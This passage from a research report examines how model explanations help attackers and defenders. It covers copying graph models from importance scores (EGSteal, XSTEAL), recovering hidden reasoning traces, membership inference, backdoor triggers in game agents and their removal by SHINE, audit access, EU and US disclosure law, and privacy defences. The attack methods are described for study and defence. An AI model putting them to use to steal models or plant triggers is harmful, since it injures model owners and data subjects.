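TARS lowered the mathematics scores of several small students, and the scores fell further as it removed more sentences. Removing sentences at random did much less harm. But TARS had no useful effect on one of the mathematics students or on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. No student had more than about 3 billion parameters. The traces also became harder to read. A language model acting as judge rated the quality of the originals 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05 after 10 deletions and 2.56 after 30.

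Zhang and colleagues point out that both defences are limited because a rival can ignore the altered trace and reconstruct one from the answer. In their experiments, the student model usually learned less from reconstructed traces than from real ones, so altering the trace may still slow a rival down.

### What readers lose when the trace is hidden

O'Shei, a software blogger, argues that a trace often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and that a customer who can't see it may discover the problem only after the agent has done something destructive. A provider that hides traces from customers can still monitor the traces itself, and can scan far more of them than any customer could. But it may not know what a particular customer told an agent to do or which of the customer's files matter, and outsiders have to rely on the provider's account of what the traces contain.

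A summary isn't always a good substitute for the full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues print a summary from GPT-5.4 mini for a problem that asked for a number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a and b are vectors. The summary describes the first step as computing "k as a + b", which makes no sense because k is a number and a + b is a vector. The final answer was correct, however, so a user who relied on this summary to check the reasoning would have found an error that the model probably never made.

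PART and TARS keep more detail, but they remove some of what an overseer would look for. TARS first deletes expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", which can mark the point where a model noticed a mistake. PART also changes the order of the steps, so a reader can no longer tell whether the model reached a conclusion by reasoning or started with it and looked for support.

Even an unedited trace may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The traces in Trace Inversion read like a model thinking through a problem, but a different model that already had the answer wrote them, so a convincing trace is little evidence of faithfulness. Some of these traces taught student models better than R1's real traces did, probably because they left out the dead ends. A trace can therefore be useful to a rival without being faithful, but a user who wants to know why an agent acted needs a faithful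 one. Unfaithfulness weakens the case for publishing traces as explanations without making publication any safer for the provider. An unfaithful trace can still serve as a warning, because a mention of a forbidden action is a reason to investigate even if the trace leaves out other things.

Outside researchers lose the chance to check any of this on the most capable models. Zhang and colleagues could compare their reconstructions with R1's real traces, but not with GPT-5.4 mini's. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned that some measures against distillation could backfire by making US companies less competitive or diverting resources from other threats, such as hacking and insiders. She also said that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. A company can share traces with a government or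 an outside evaluator without publishing them, and a reviewer may need only a few hundred, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a rival would collect for training.

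## How much do explanations add to what attackers can already do?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reconstructed reasoning traces improved a student model about half as much as R1's real traces did. For a rival who could reconstruct the traces, R1's open traces therefore added only the other half of the benefit. What any kind of explanation adds can be measured the same way, by subtracting what an attacker could achieve without it from what they can achieve with it.

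### Comparing an attack with and without the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues write the added risk of an explanation as a difference:

added risk = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of the attack A. The attacker has the model's ordinary output o, the explanation e, outside knowledge K and a budget of Q queries. Only e differs between the two terms. If M measures an error, such as the error in guessing someone's income, the sign reverses. Researchers can also hold the success rate fixed and count the queries saved. The MEGEX experiments come close to this comparison because they used nearly the same architectures and training choices for the older attack.

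Most papers don't test the same attack with and without explanations. A new attack usually differs from older ones in several other ways too, such as the precision of the predictions, the attacker's data, the design of the copied model, the optimiser or the way of choosing queries. Suppose an old attack without explanations reaches 80% agreement and a new one with explanations reaches 90%. If the new attack would have reached 87% without them, the explanations added 3 points and the other changes added 7. Liu and colleagues' membership attack, for example, beat older attacks even without an explanation.

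Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*. They trained some copies of image classifiers on predictions alone and others on predictions plus explanations. The copies trained on both have a shared layer followed by two branches, one for learning the target's labels and one for its explanations. Adding explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. These are the largest gains in tests of four types of explanation, so a typical gain would be smaller. Classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are easy to copy from predictions alone, which probably left little room for improvement.

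Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 58% to 77% in an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on recordings of brain activity.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows or can compute. Shokri and colleagues found that gradients didn't help an attacker who could already calculate the model's loss. But a stranger who obtains a customer's Shapley values can learn a lot from them, because they may otherwise have little more than general statistics about customers.

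### Copying a model that reads molecules

A graph neural network works on data made of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It might predict whether a compound causes mutations, and an explanation might score how important each atom was to that prediction. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called EGSteal that uses these scores in two ways.

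First, EGSteal trains the copy to rank the atoms in the same order as the target. For every pair in which the target ranks atom i above atom j, the copy incurs a penalty of

−log σ(E′ᵢ − E′ⱼ)

where E′ is the copy's own importance score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the copy scores atom i higher by 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores atom i lower by 2, the penalty is 2.13. The attack uses the order because different explanation methods produce scores on very different scales.

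Second, it makes extra training examples without further queries. It deletes atoms that the target ranks as unimportant, or changes their bonds, and assumes that the target's answer stays the same.

The table shows agreement with the target. The basic attack trains on predictions alone and is essentially EGSteal without its two uses of explanations. The next column shows the best of three other attacks that don't use explanations.

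| Dataset | Basic attack | Best other attack without explanations | EGSteal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| NCI109 | 74.4% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| AIDS | 87.7% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| HIV | 95.0% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Tox21 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| BACE | 28.7% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

On NCI109, explanations raised the basic attack's agreement with the target by 11.59 points. EGSteal beat the best alternative by 9.29 points, although that alternative also used the target's numerical scores. The choice of baseline matters far more on BACE, where EGSteal gained 36 points over the basic attack but 4 over the best alternative. The basic attack's 28.7% agreement on BACE is strange for a task with two possible answers, since reversing every answer would have given 71.3% and beaten EGSteal. The figure may be a misprint, or the attack may have failed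 to copy the target.

On HIV and Tox21, EGSteal's copy agreed with the original model less often than a copy made without explanations. But most molecules in these datasets have the same label, so a copy can reach high agreement by always predicting that label. The best other attack's copy probably did this on HIV, because its agreement was 97.56% with no measurable variation over five runs. EGSteal had the highest AUC on both datasets, and AUC doesn't reward always predicting the same label.

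The gain also depended on the explanation method. On NCI109, it was 11.59 points when the target used Graph-CAM and 11.03 with the related Grad-CAM, but only 3.35 to 4.10 with three other methods. EGSteal calculates the copy's importance scores with Graph-CAM, so the largest gains came when the target used the same method or a related one.

Ma and colleagues also adapted two image attacks that use explanations. On the first four datasets in the table, the attack based on Milli and colleagues' gradient matching scored within 1.4 points of the basic attack. The other, XaMEA from *Explanation leaks* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023), scored 0.5 to 4.9 points worse. An attacker can always ignore an explanation, so a score below the basic attack's means that the attack used the explanation badly. A difference near zero may mean only that nobody has found a good way to use it yet.

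### A 32-point gain and a half-point gain

*Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?* (Nimase, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information. The service returns only a label and a mask that marks each part of the graph as important or unimportant. The paper's attack, XSTEAL, looks for pairs of nearly identical graphs that the target labels differently, because the decision boundary runs between them.

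XSTEAL's first step doesn't use explanations. It removes each link in turn and checks whether the label changes. If this finds too few pairs, it tests random changes to the remaining graphs, flips the links that seem most likely to change the label, and repeats. The mask narrows the search. In a molecule with 18 atoms, it reduces the candidates from 153 possible links to about 40.

On Tox21, XSTEAL's copy matched the target's prediction on 92.9% of test graphs, compared with 60.7% for a copy trained on randomly chosen graphs. This 32-point difference is the paper's headline gain. With two other target architectures, the best gains on the same dataset were about 6 and 9 points.

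The comparison is also uneven, because Nimase and colleagues gave each copy the same number of training graphs but did not give each attacker the same number of queries. They estimate that the guided search takes about 400 queries per graph in each round, while labelling a random graph takes one.

When XSTEAL chose candidate links at random instead of using explanations, agreement on NCI1 fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. The random runs on AIDS and Tox21 hadn't finished after a week. The mask may therefore save a lot of effort, but it added just half a point of agreement in the only completed test, and nobody knows how much of the 32 points on Tox21 came from the explanations.

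### What withholding an explanation still protects

An attacker may be able to derive an explanation that the service withholds. XaMEA has versions for targets that release no explanations, and Oksuz and colleagues report that the derived explanations preserved part of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when they reconstructed faces using guessed saliency maps.

An explanation that an attacker derives from the target's answers contains no information beyond those answers, but it helps the attacker make better use of them. A company deciding whether to withhold explanations should therefore compare the explanation it would release with the best one an attacker could derive. If the derived explanation already gives the attacker most of the advantage, withholding the company's explanation removes only the small part that remains.

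Deriving the explanation isn't always the attacker's most efficient option, though. Estimating the full gradient for one MNIST image takes 785 predictions, so replacing the 10 gradient queries in Milli and colleagues' MNIST experiment would take 7,850. But they produced an equally accurate copy of the model with 1,000 ordinary predictions. The gradients therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of 100, which is large but far below 785.

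Withholding explanations protects a service that limits queries. An attacker can still use LIME to generate explanations from the service's predictions, but each explanation can require thousands of predictions, so a daily cap that hardly affects an honest applicant could make this very slow. The extra queries also give the operator a better chance of noticing the attack.

Withholding explanations also protects information that an attacker can't calculate. Nobody can run SHAP on a stranger's loan application without having the application. Outsiders also can't compute influence scores or obtain a past borrower's record that a counterfactual explanation might have contained.

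How much an explanation of an agent helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker can practise. Someone who can play thousands of games against the agent can learn when to attack, as Yu and colleagues' attacker did. A summary is more useful to someone who gets only one attempt or can't watch the agent beforehand.

### Is secrecy a good defence?

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while their design stays secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, and it should be easy to change. By this standard, a fraud detector that fails as soon as someone sees its explanations was already weak before they were released.

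Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to machine learning, because a trained classifier has no separate key. The owner wants to hide the weights that define the decision boundary, and replacing them is less effective than changing a password. A new model trained on similar records for the same purpose will tend to have a similar boundary, so inputs that fooled the old model may fool the new one too. It also doesn't help protect private data, such as patient records, because the data is itself the secret. The principle is still useful for planning. For example, a lender can assume that fraudsters know what income qualifies for a loan, and ask for payslips as proof.

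In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming an automated decision as changing one's behaviour to alter the algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to measure. An applicant who falsely claims to own two pets is gaming the lender, while one who pays off a debt and becomes a safer borrower is not. They don't treat all gaming as harmful, and they weigh how both gaming and organisations' countermeasures affect accuracy, fairness, efficiency and people's autonomy.

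Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that disclosure allows gaming in far fewer situations than industry and government commonly believe. To game a model, a person must be able to change the features it uses without too much effort or expense, and without also changing the quality those features are meant to measure. A loan applicant can't undo a missed payment from two years ago, however clearly the lender explains its importance. Their argument is weakest for malware and fraud, where attackers control much of the input and can try again with little effort.

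Secrecy can even make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

error when applicants have to guess the rule − error when the rule is public

Suppose people with a true credit score of at least 600 repay their loans, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 40 points. A lender that expects this sets the pass mark at 640. If the mark is public, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it and nobody below 600 can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

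Now suppose the lender hides the mark and applicants believe it is 620. Someone with a true score of 610 inflates it to 620 and is still 20 points short. Someone with 630 thinks they have already passed and does nothing. The lender refuses everyone with a true score between 600 and 640, all of whom would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues proved a condition under which the price of opacity is positive, and tested how secrecy affects a classifier designed to withstand gaming. Their result doesn't mean that publishing the rule is always better. In the example, a hidden pass mark of 600 would work just as well if applicants knew nothing about it and nobody inflated their score. Secrecy causes trouble when people know enough to try to game the rule but not enough to do it correctly. The argument also matters less for a malware detector, because makers of harmless software rarely adjust their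 files to get past it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

No publicly documented criminal attack on a deployed system seems to have relied on a saliency map, feature scores, a counterfactual or a policy summary. The 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed are researchers' experiments, including the tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM software. Pachl and colleagues, who surveyed more than 70 publications, also took their examples from the scientific literature.

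Reasoning traces are the exception, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported real attempts to extract them. But those attackers mostly wanted reasoning that the companies had withheld.

In a 2019 attack on Proofpoint's commercial email filter, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that the filter left its numerical scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used the copy to work out how to write emails that would score well. The scores gave outsiders more information than the decision to deliver or block a message, although they weren't meant as explanations.

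The lack of reported cases may mean that criminals have easier methods, such as lying on a form and seeing what happens, or that victims don't notice the attacks. An attacker who copies a model with a few hundred counterfactuals can look like an ordinary customer, and can spread the requests over several accounts.

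## What do explanations contribute to oversight, and what does the law require?

A lender that worries about attackers can't simply stop explaining its decisions. European and American law both entitle a refused applicant to some account of the reasons, and other people need explanations to check that the system works. But these people have different jobs, and few of them need the kind of explanation that helps an attacker most.

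### Who needs an explanation, and for what?

According to Allana and colleagues, developers use explanations to find errors in their data and to choose between models of similar accuracy, while compliance officers use them to check whether a model complies with the law. Pachl and colleagues also include professionals who work with a system's output, such as physicians. The table applies these groups to the loan example and adds the general public.

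| Recipient | Task | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Contest the decision | The reasons for this refusal and the data behind them |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Accept the decision, override it or stop the system | A sign that this decision may be wrong, in time to act |
| Auditor | Test for bias and other faults | Results for many applicants, and perhaps access to the model |
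| Developer | Repair a fault | The inputs or training records that caused it |
| Public | Judge whether the lender should use the system at all | How often it makes mistakes, and about whom |

The developer needs the most detailed explanations but already has the model's weights, so explanations that stay inside the company add little to the attack surface. A refused applicant doesn't need gradients, although an attacker posing as an applicant could use them. Anything published also reaches attackers, but much public oversight needs only error rates, which reveal little about where the decision boundary lies.

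### Finding a hidden trigger in an agent

Some of the strongest evidence that explanations help defenders comes from agents with backdoors. Suppose a company buys a trained agent from a supplier who has planted a trigger that makes the agent act badly. The trigger might be a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on the screen, or an opponent who stands still for a few moments. The company doesn't know what the trigger is and has no environment out of the attacker's reach.

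Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, used explanations to find such triggers and remove their effect. SHINE starts with recorded games and applies EDGE, which Guo and colleagues had used to time attacks, to find the steps that did most to lose a game. It then looks for the features that drove the agent's actions at those steps. To do this, it multiplies each observation s by a mask m of ones and zeros and gives the result to the agent's policy π:

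masked action = π(s × m)

SHINE hides as many features as it can while keeping the agent's action close to the original. If a patch in the corner made the agent move the wrong way, hiding the rest of the screen changes the action little, so the patch stays visible. SHINE then averages the remaining features over the selected steps to reconstruct the trigger.

Finally, SHINE retrains the agent in the contaminated environment to earn more reward, but limits how much its choices can change in states that seem free of the trigger. Yuan and colleagues proved that limiting the largest change also limits how much the agent's reward changes when no trigger is present. The algorithm instead limits the average change, over states it estimates to be clean, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

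The table shows win rates when the trigger could appear at any step. QMIX and COMA are two ways of training a team of agents.

| Task | Backdoored agent | Ordinary retraining | SHINE | Agent without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| Sumo wrestling | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
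| Ant race | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 53.5% |

SHINE brought every backdoored agent within about four points of an agent that never had a backdoor. EDGE alone had improved ordinary agents much less, which had no single planted fault to remove.

Only part of SHINE's lead over ordinary retraining comes from the explanation, because SHINE also limits how far the agent can change. Yuan and colleagues therefore kept their retraining method but took the trigger from FeatureRE, a method designed for classifiers. The QMIX team then won only 33.2% of its games. The drop is surprisingly large, given that FeatureRE's reconstruction of the trigger scored 0.896 for accuracy, close to SHINE's 0.936. In Pong, leaving out the EDGE step made both the reconstruction and the repaired agent worse.

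SHINE works only after the trigger has caused some failures, which could be too late for a self-driving car. In Pong, 20 losses and 180 wins were enough, and the whole process usually took about 17 hours on one graphics processor. *PolicyGuard*, a 2026 paper that uses SHINE as a comparison, aims to detect backdoors at each step while the agent is running. For SHINE, Yuan and colleagues also assume a single backdoor and, for triggers added to the agent's view, a fixed shape and position. They didn't test an attacker who tries to fool the explanation method itself.

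The defender in these experiments created the explanations and used them privately. The benefit to security didn't depend on releasing anything to users.

Developers can't count on every explanation method to find a fault. Cheng and colleagues report that influence scores for training examples have performed poorly on large language models. This may be because the scores measure changes in a model's weights, which don't always produce matching changes in its behaviour.

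### Do explanations help people catch errors?

SHINE searches for the trigger automatically, but a loan officer or doctor has to notice from an explanation that something is wrong. Experiments on whether people can do this have had mixed results.

In an early success for explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method, LIME, on a classifier they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But snow is easy to see in a picture, and the researchers had chosen the flaw themselves.

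Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, in which users didn't know in advance which misleading cue the model had learned. The explanations were poor at revealing the cue, particularly when it was something like a slight blur, which has no location to highlight. Some explanations also pointed to cues that the model wasn't using.

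Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model's weights predicted its output better, but they were less able to notice and correct a large error the model made on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

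Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps of the chest X-ray were added as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the heat maps did not reliably protect against the biased model.

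Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI system that sometimes got them wrong. In difficult mazes, explanations that made checking easier reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Anyone can trace a path through a maze, but a clinician who sees a highlighted patch of lung still has to work out whether it supports the diagnosis. Saliency maps of game-playing agents pose a similar problem, since a plausible reading of the map can be wrong.

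### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can test a lender's model from outside by sending pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only outputs, as in this test, can't study the system's parts separately, may get misleading results from a limited set of tests, and learns little about how to fix a fault. They also argue that explanations derived from outputs alone are often unreliable.

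"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have white-box access, which would let them search for failures with gradients, examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see what it can be made to do. It also argues for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. White-box access could help auditors find a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. A test on a million ordinary inputs might never include the trigger, so the model would pass. SHINE, a defense against backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, searches for the trigger using gradients from the agent's policy network, which an outside user wouldn't normally have.

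The main objection is that each additional person with access makes the model more likely to leak. A rival could bribe or hack an auditor, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without taking the weights away, either through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, and that developers can bind them to confidentiality by contract, as other industries do.

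The controlled interface doesn't solve the problem by itself. Milli and colleagues copied models through an interface that returned gradients but didn't release the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller language models for under $20, using detailed outputs from its ordinary commercial interface. The stronger part of the reply is that the developer knows who an auditor is, can log the auditor's queries and can sue, whereas a stranger with a web account is much harder to hold responsible.

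### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

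In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

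That would have given anyone who received it most of the scoring model. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that companies must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles they actually applied, even when these are complex. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. For profiling like this, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

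That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so attackers can also use the form the judges suggested. But the ruling doesn't require the nearest counterfactual, an exact one, or an online tool that explains invented applications. People have a right to information about their own data "at reasonable intervals", and Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company charge for excessive requests or refuse them. An attacker relying on this right would need many real people to make requests. A group that collected several hundred refusal letters might still be able to copy the model, since Dissanayake and Dutta made good copies using only explanations of refusals.

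Companies can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one or expose other people's personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person should see. Austria therefore can't apply a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court can examine details that would be risky to send to every applicant.

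### Explanations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe gradients, SHAP or any other explanation method, and the instructions go to the deploying organisation rather than the public.

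Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments on clinicians suggest that a heat map alone would not be enough to meet these requirements.

Article 15 requires the same systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The threats it lists include poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which cover most of the ways attackers use explanations. According to a recital in the 2026 amendment, a product that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit a product's attack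 surface, including its external interfaces, and an explanation service seems to be one such interface.

None of these three articles applies yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is in the first group.

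Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A lender could comply by explaining that the applicant's existing debts led to a score that counted heavily against them. That explanation reveals much less than a counterfactual would.

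The starting date for the Article 86 right is less clear. The article lies outside the postponed sections, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for remaining provisions that the amendment didn't postpone. On that reading, the right already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until December 2027.

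### Notices of refused credit in the United States

American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

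The commentary also describes ways of choosing the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a simple points system, this method gives the same ranking as the SHAP scores in the loan example. The notice would list existing debt and income but leave out the points. An attacker would learn which features mattered most, but couldn't calculate the weight on income or the pass mark.

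A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score from a consumer reporting agency to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Someone trying to copy the scoring model could use these disclosures, but each score is based on a real person's credit history, which takes much longer to change than a number on a form.

### What regulators tell companies about the risks

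The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does discuss gaming in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute. It accepts that people may exploit a model if they know too much about the reasons for its decisions. It says that a company has a stronger case for limiting explanations when it is looking for wrongdoing such as fraud, but should still explain as much as it can. The regulator's separate *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* warns that some explanation methods can make privacy attacks easier, and tells companies not to confuse protecting their commercial interests with protecting personal data.

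The guidance is less helpful about model theft. The 2020 document treats this mainly as a question of commercial secrecy. It says the explanations it recommends don't require companies to disclose source code or algorithmic trade secrets, but the attackers who copied models from counterfactuals and feature scores did so without the source code.

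## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can add defences when it trains the model, when it produces each explanation or prediction, and when it decides who receives them. It first has to know what it wants to protect, because a defence that hides who was in the training data may do nothing to stop a rival from copying the model.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the result of a calculation. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record,

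Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S is any set of possible results, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a membership attack wrongly flags 0.1% of people who weren't in the training data. Ignoring δ, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 0.1% of those who were. With an ε of 1, that limit is 0.27%. With an ε of 9, e^ε is about 8,100, so the formula sets no useful limit.

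Developers usually protect neural networks this way by training them with a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using gradients calculated from the training records. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's gradient, averages the gradients and adds random noise, so no single record can have much influence on the weights.

If a model is trained with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers any explanation computed only from the model. Anyone with the model could compute the explanation themselves, so it can't reveal more about the training records than the model does. But the guarantee doesn't cover explanation methods that go back to the private data, such as SHAP with customer records as its background data, or a counterfactual method that returns a past borrower's record.

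Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed explanations that protect the data used to produce them. Each new explanation adds to the privacy loss, which is bounded by a parameter ε. By the simplest accounting, 100 explanations with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 10. Their method limits the loss by reusing explanations it has already released. The explanations got worse as the researchers required stronger privacy from the underlying model.

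Differentially private training protects only people whose records are in the training data. Someone who steals a new applicant's Shapley values can still work out the applicant's income. Private training doesn't prevent model copying either. If a lender trains a linear model with DP-SGD, the noise changes the weights, but one gradient query still reveals the final ones.

Oksuz and colleagues report that, in tests by Liu and colleagues, practical DP-SGD settings weakened membership attacks but could badly damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. They also cite a warning from Pawelczyk and colleagues that private training may move the decision boundary and make advice to refused applicants harder to act on.

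### Clipping, masking and adding noise

A company can also alter explanations after training, without changing the model. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, to make membership inference harder. For saliency maps and four similar methods, it edits the scores in three steps. If three pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, clipping at 0.5 lowers the first to 0.5, masking scores below 0.1 sets the last to zero, and random noise then shifts all three slightly. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, it searches for settings that leak less, for example by dividing the image into fewer regions.

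They report that these changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% while reducing usefulness by an average of at most 3.3%. The table shows some of their results on photographs of traffic signs. Each figure is the share of training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. The private model used an ε of 9 and lost 2.5% of its usefulness as a classifier.

| Explanation | Default settings | DeepLeak | Private training |
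|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 5.84% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| LIME | 21.52% | 0.13% | 18.47% |
| SHAP | 28.83% | 0.29% | 8.23% |
| Integrated gradients | 43.52% | 15.88% | 0.39% |
| Representative examples (ProtoDash) | 52.96% | 0.00% | 14.15% |

The small loss of usefulness is weak reassurance, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank saliency map never changes, so it would get a perfect score. The 3.3% figure averages only the cases in which stability got worse, and the largest loss was 8.4%.

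Results from this attack may also overstate the leakage. When trained in the standard way, the attack identified at most 0.52% of training images on CIFAR-10. It became much stronger when the researchers trained it with non-member images from a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to tell the two distributions apart. They also chose DeepLeak's settings by testing them against this attack, so a different attack might still succeed.

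Noise has done much less to prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues report a test by Yan and colleagues in which the service altered its explanations the way an attacker alters an image to fool a classifier. This changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The altered explanations probably kept the broad pattern the copy learned from. The copy also learned from the predictions, which the service did not alter.

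If a service adds fresh random noise to each explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. The service can prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it for repeat requests, although the attacker may get around that by changing the input slightly.

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) adds randomness to explanations to stop the kind of poisoning attack that Severi and colleagues used on malware classifiers, where the attacker uses explanations to choose features for a hidden trigger. XRand randomly reorders some of the top features, so the attacker can't be sure which ones matter most. It chooses the probabilities so that the altered explanation still describes the model's behaviour as closely as possible. But honest analysts also see the wrong order. Oksuz and colleagues point out that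 the published tests don't cover model copying, membership inference or the recovery of private data.

### Private and anonymous counterfactuals

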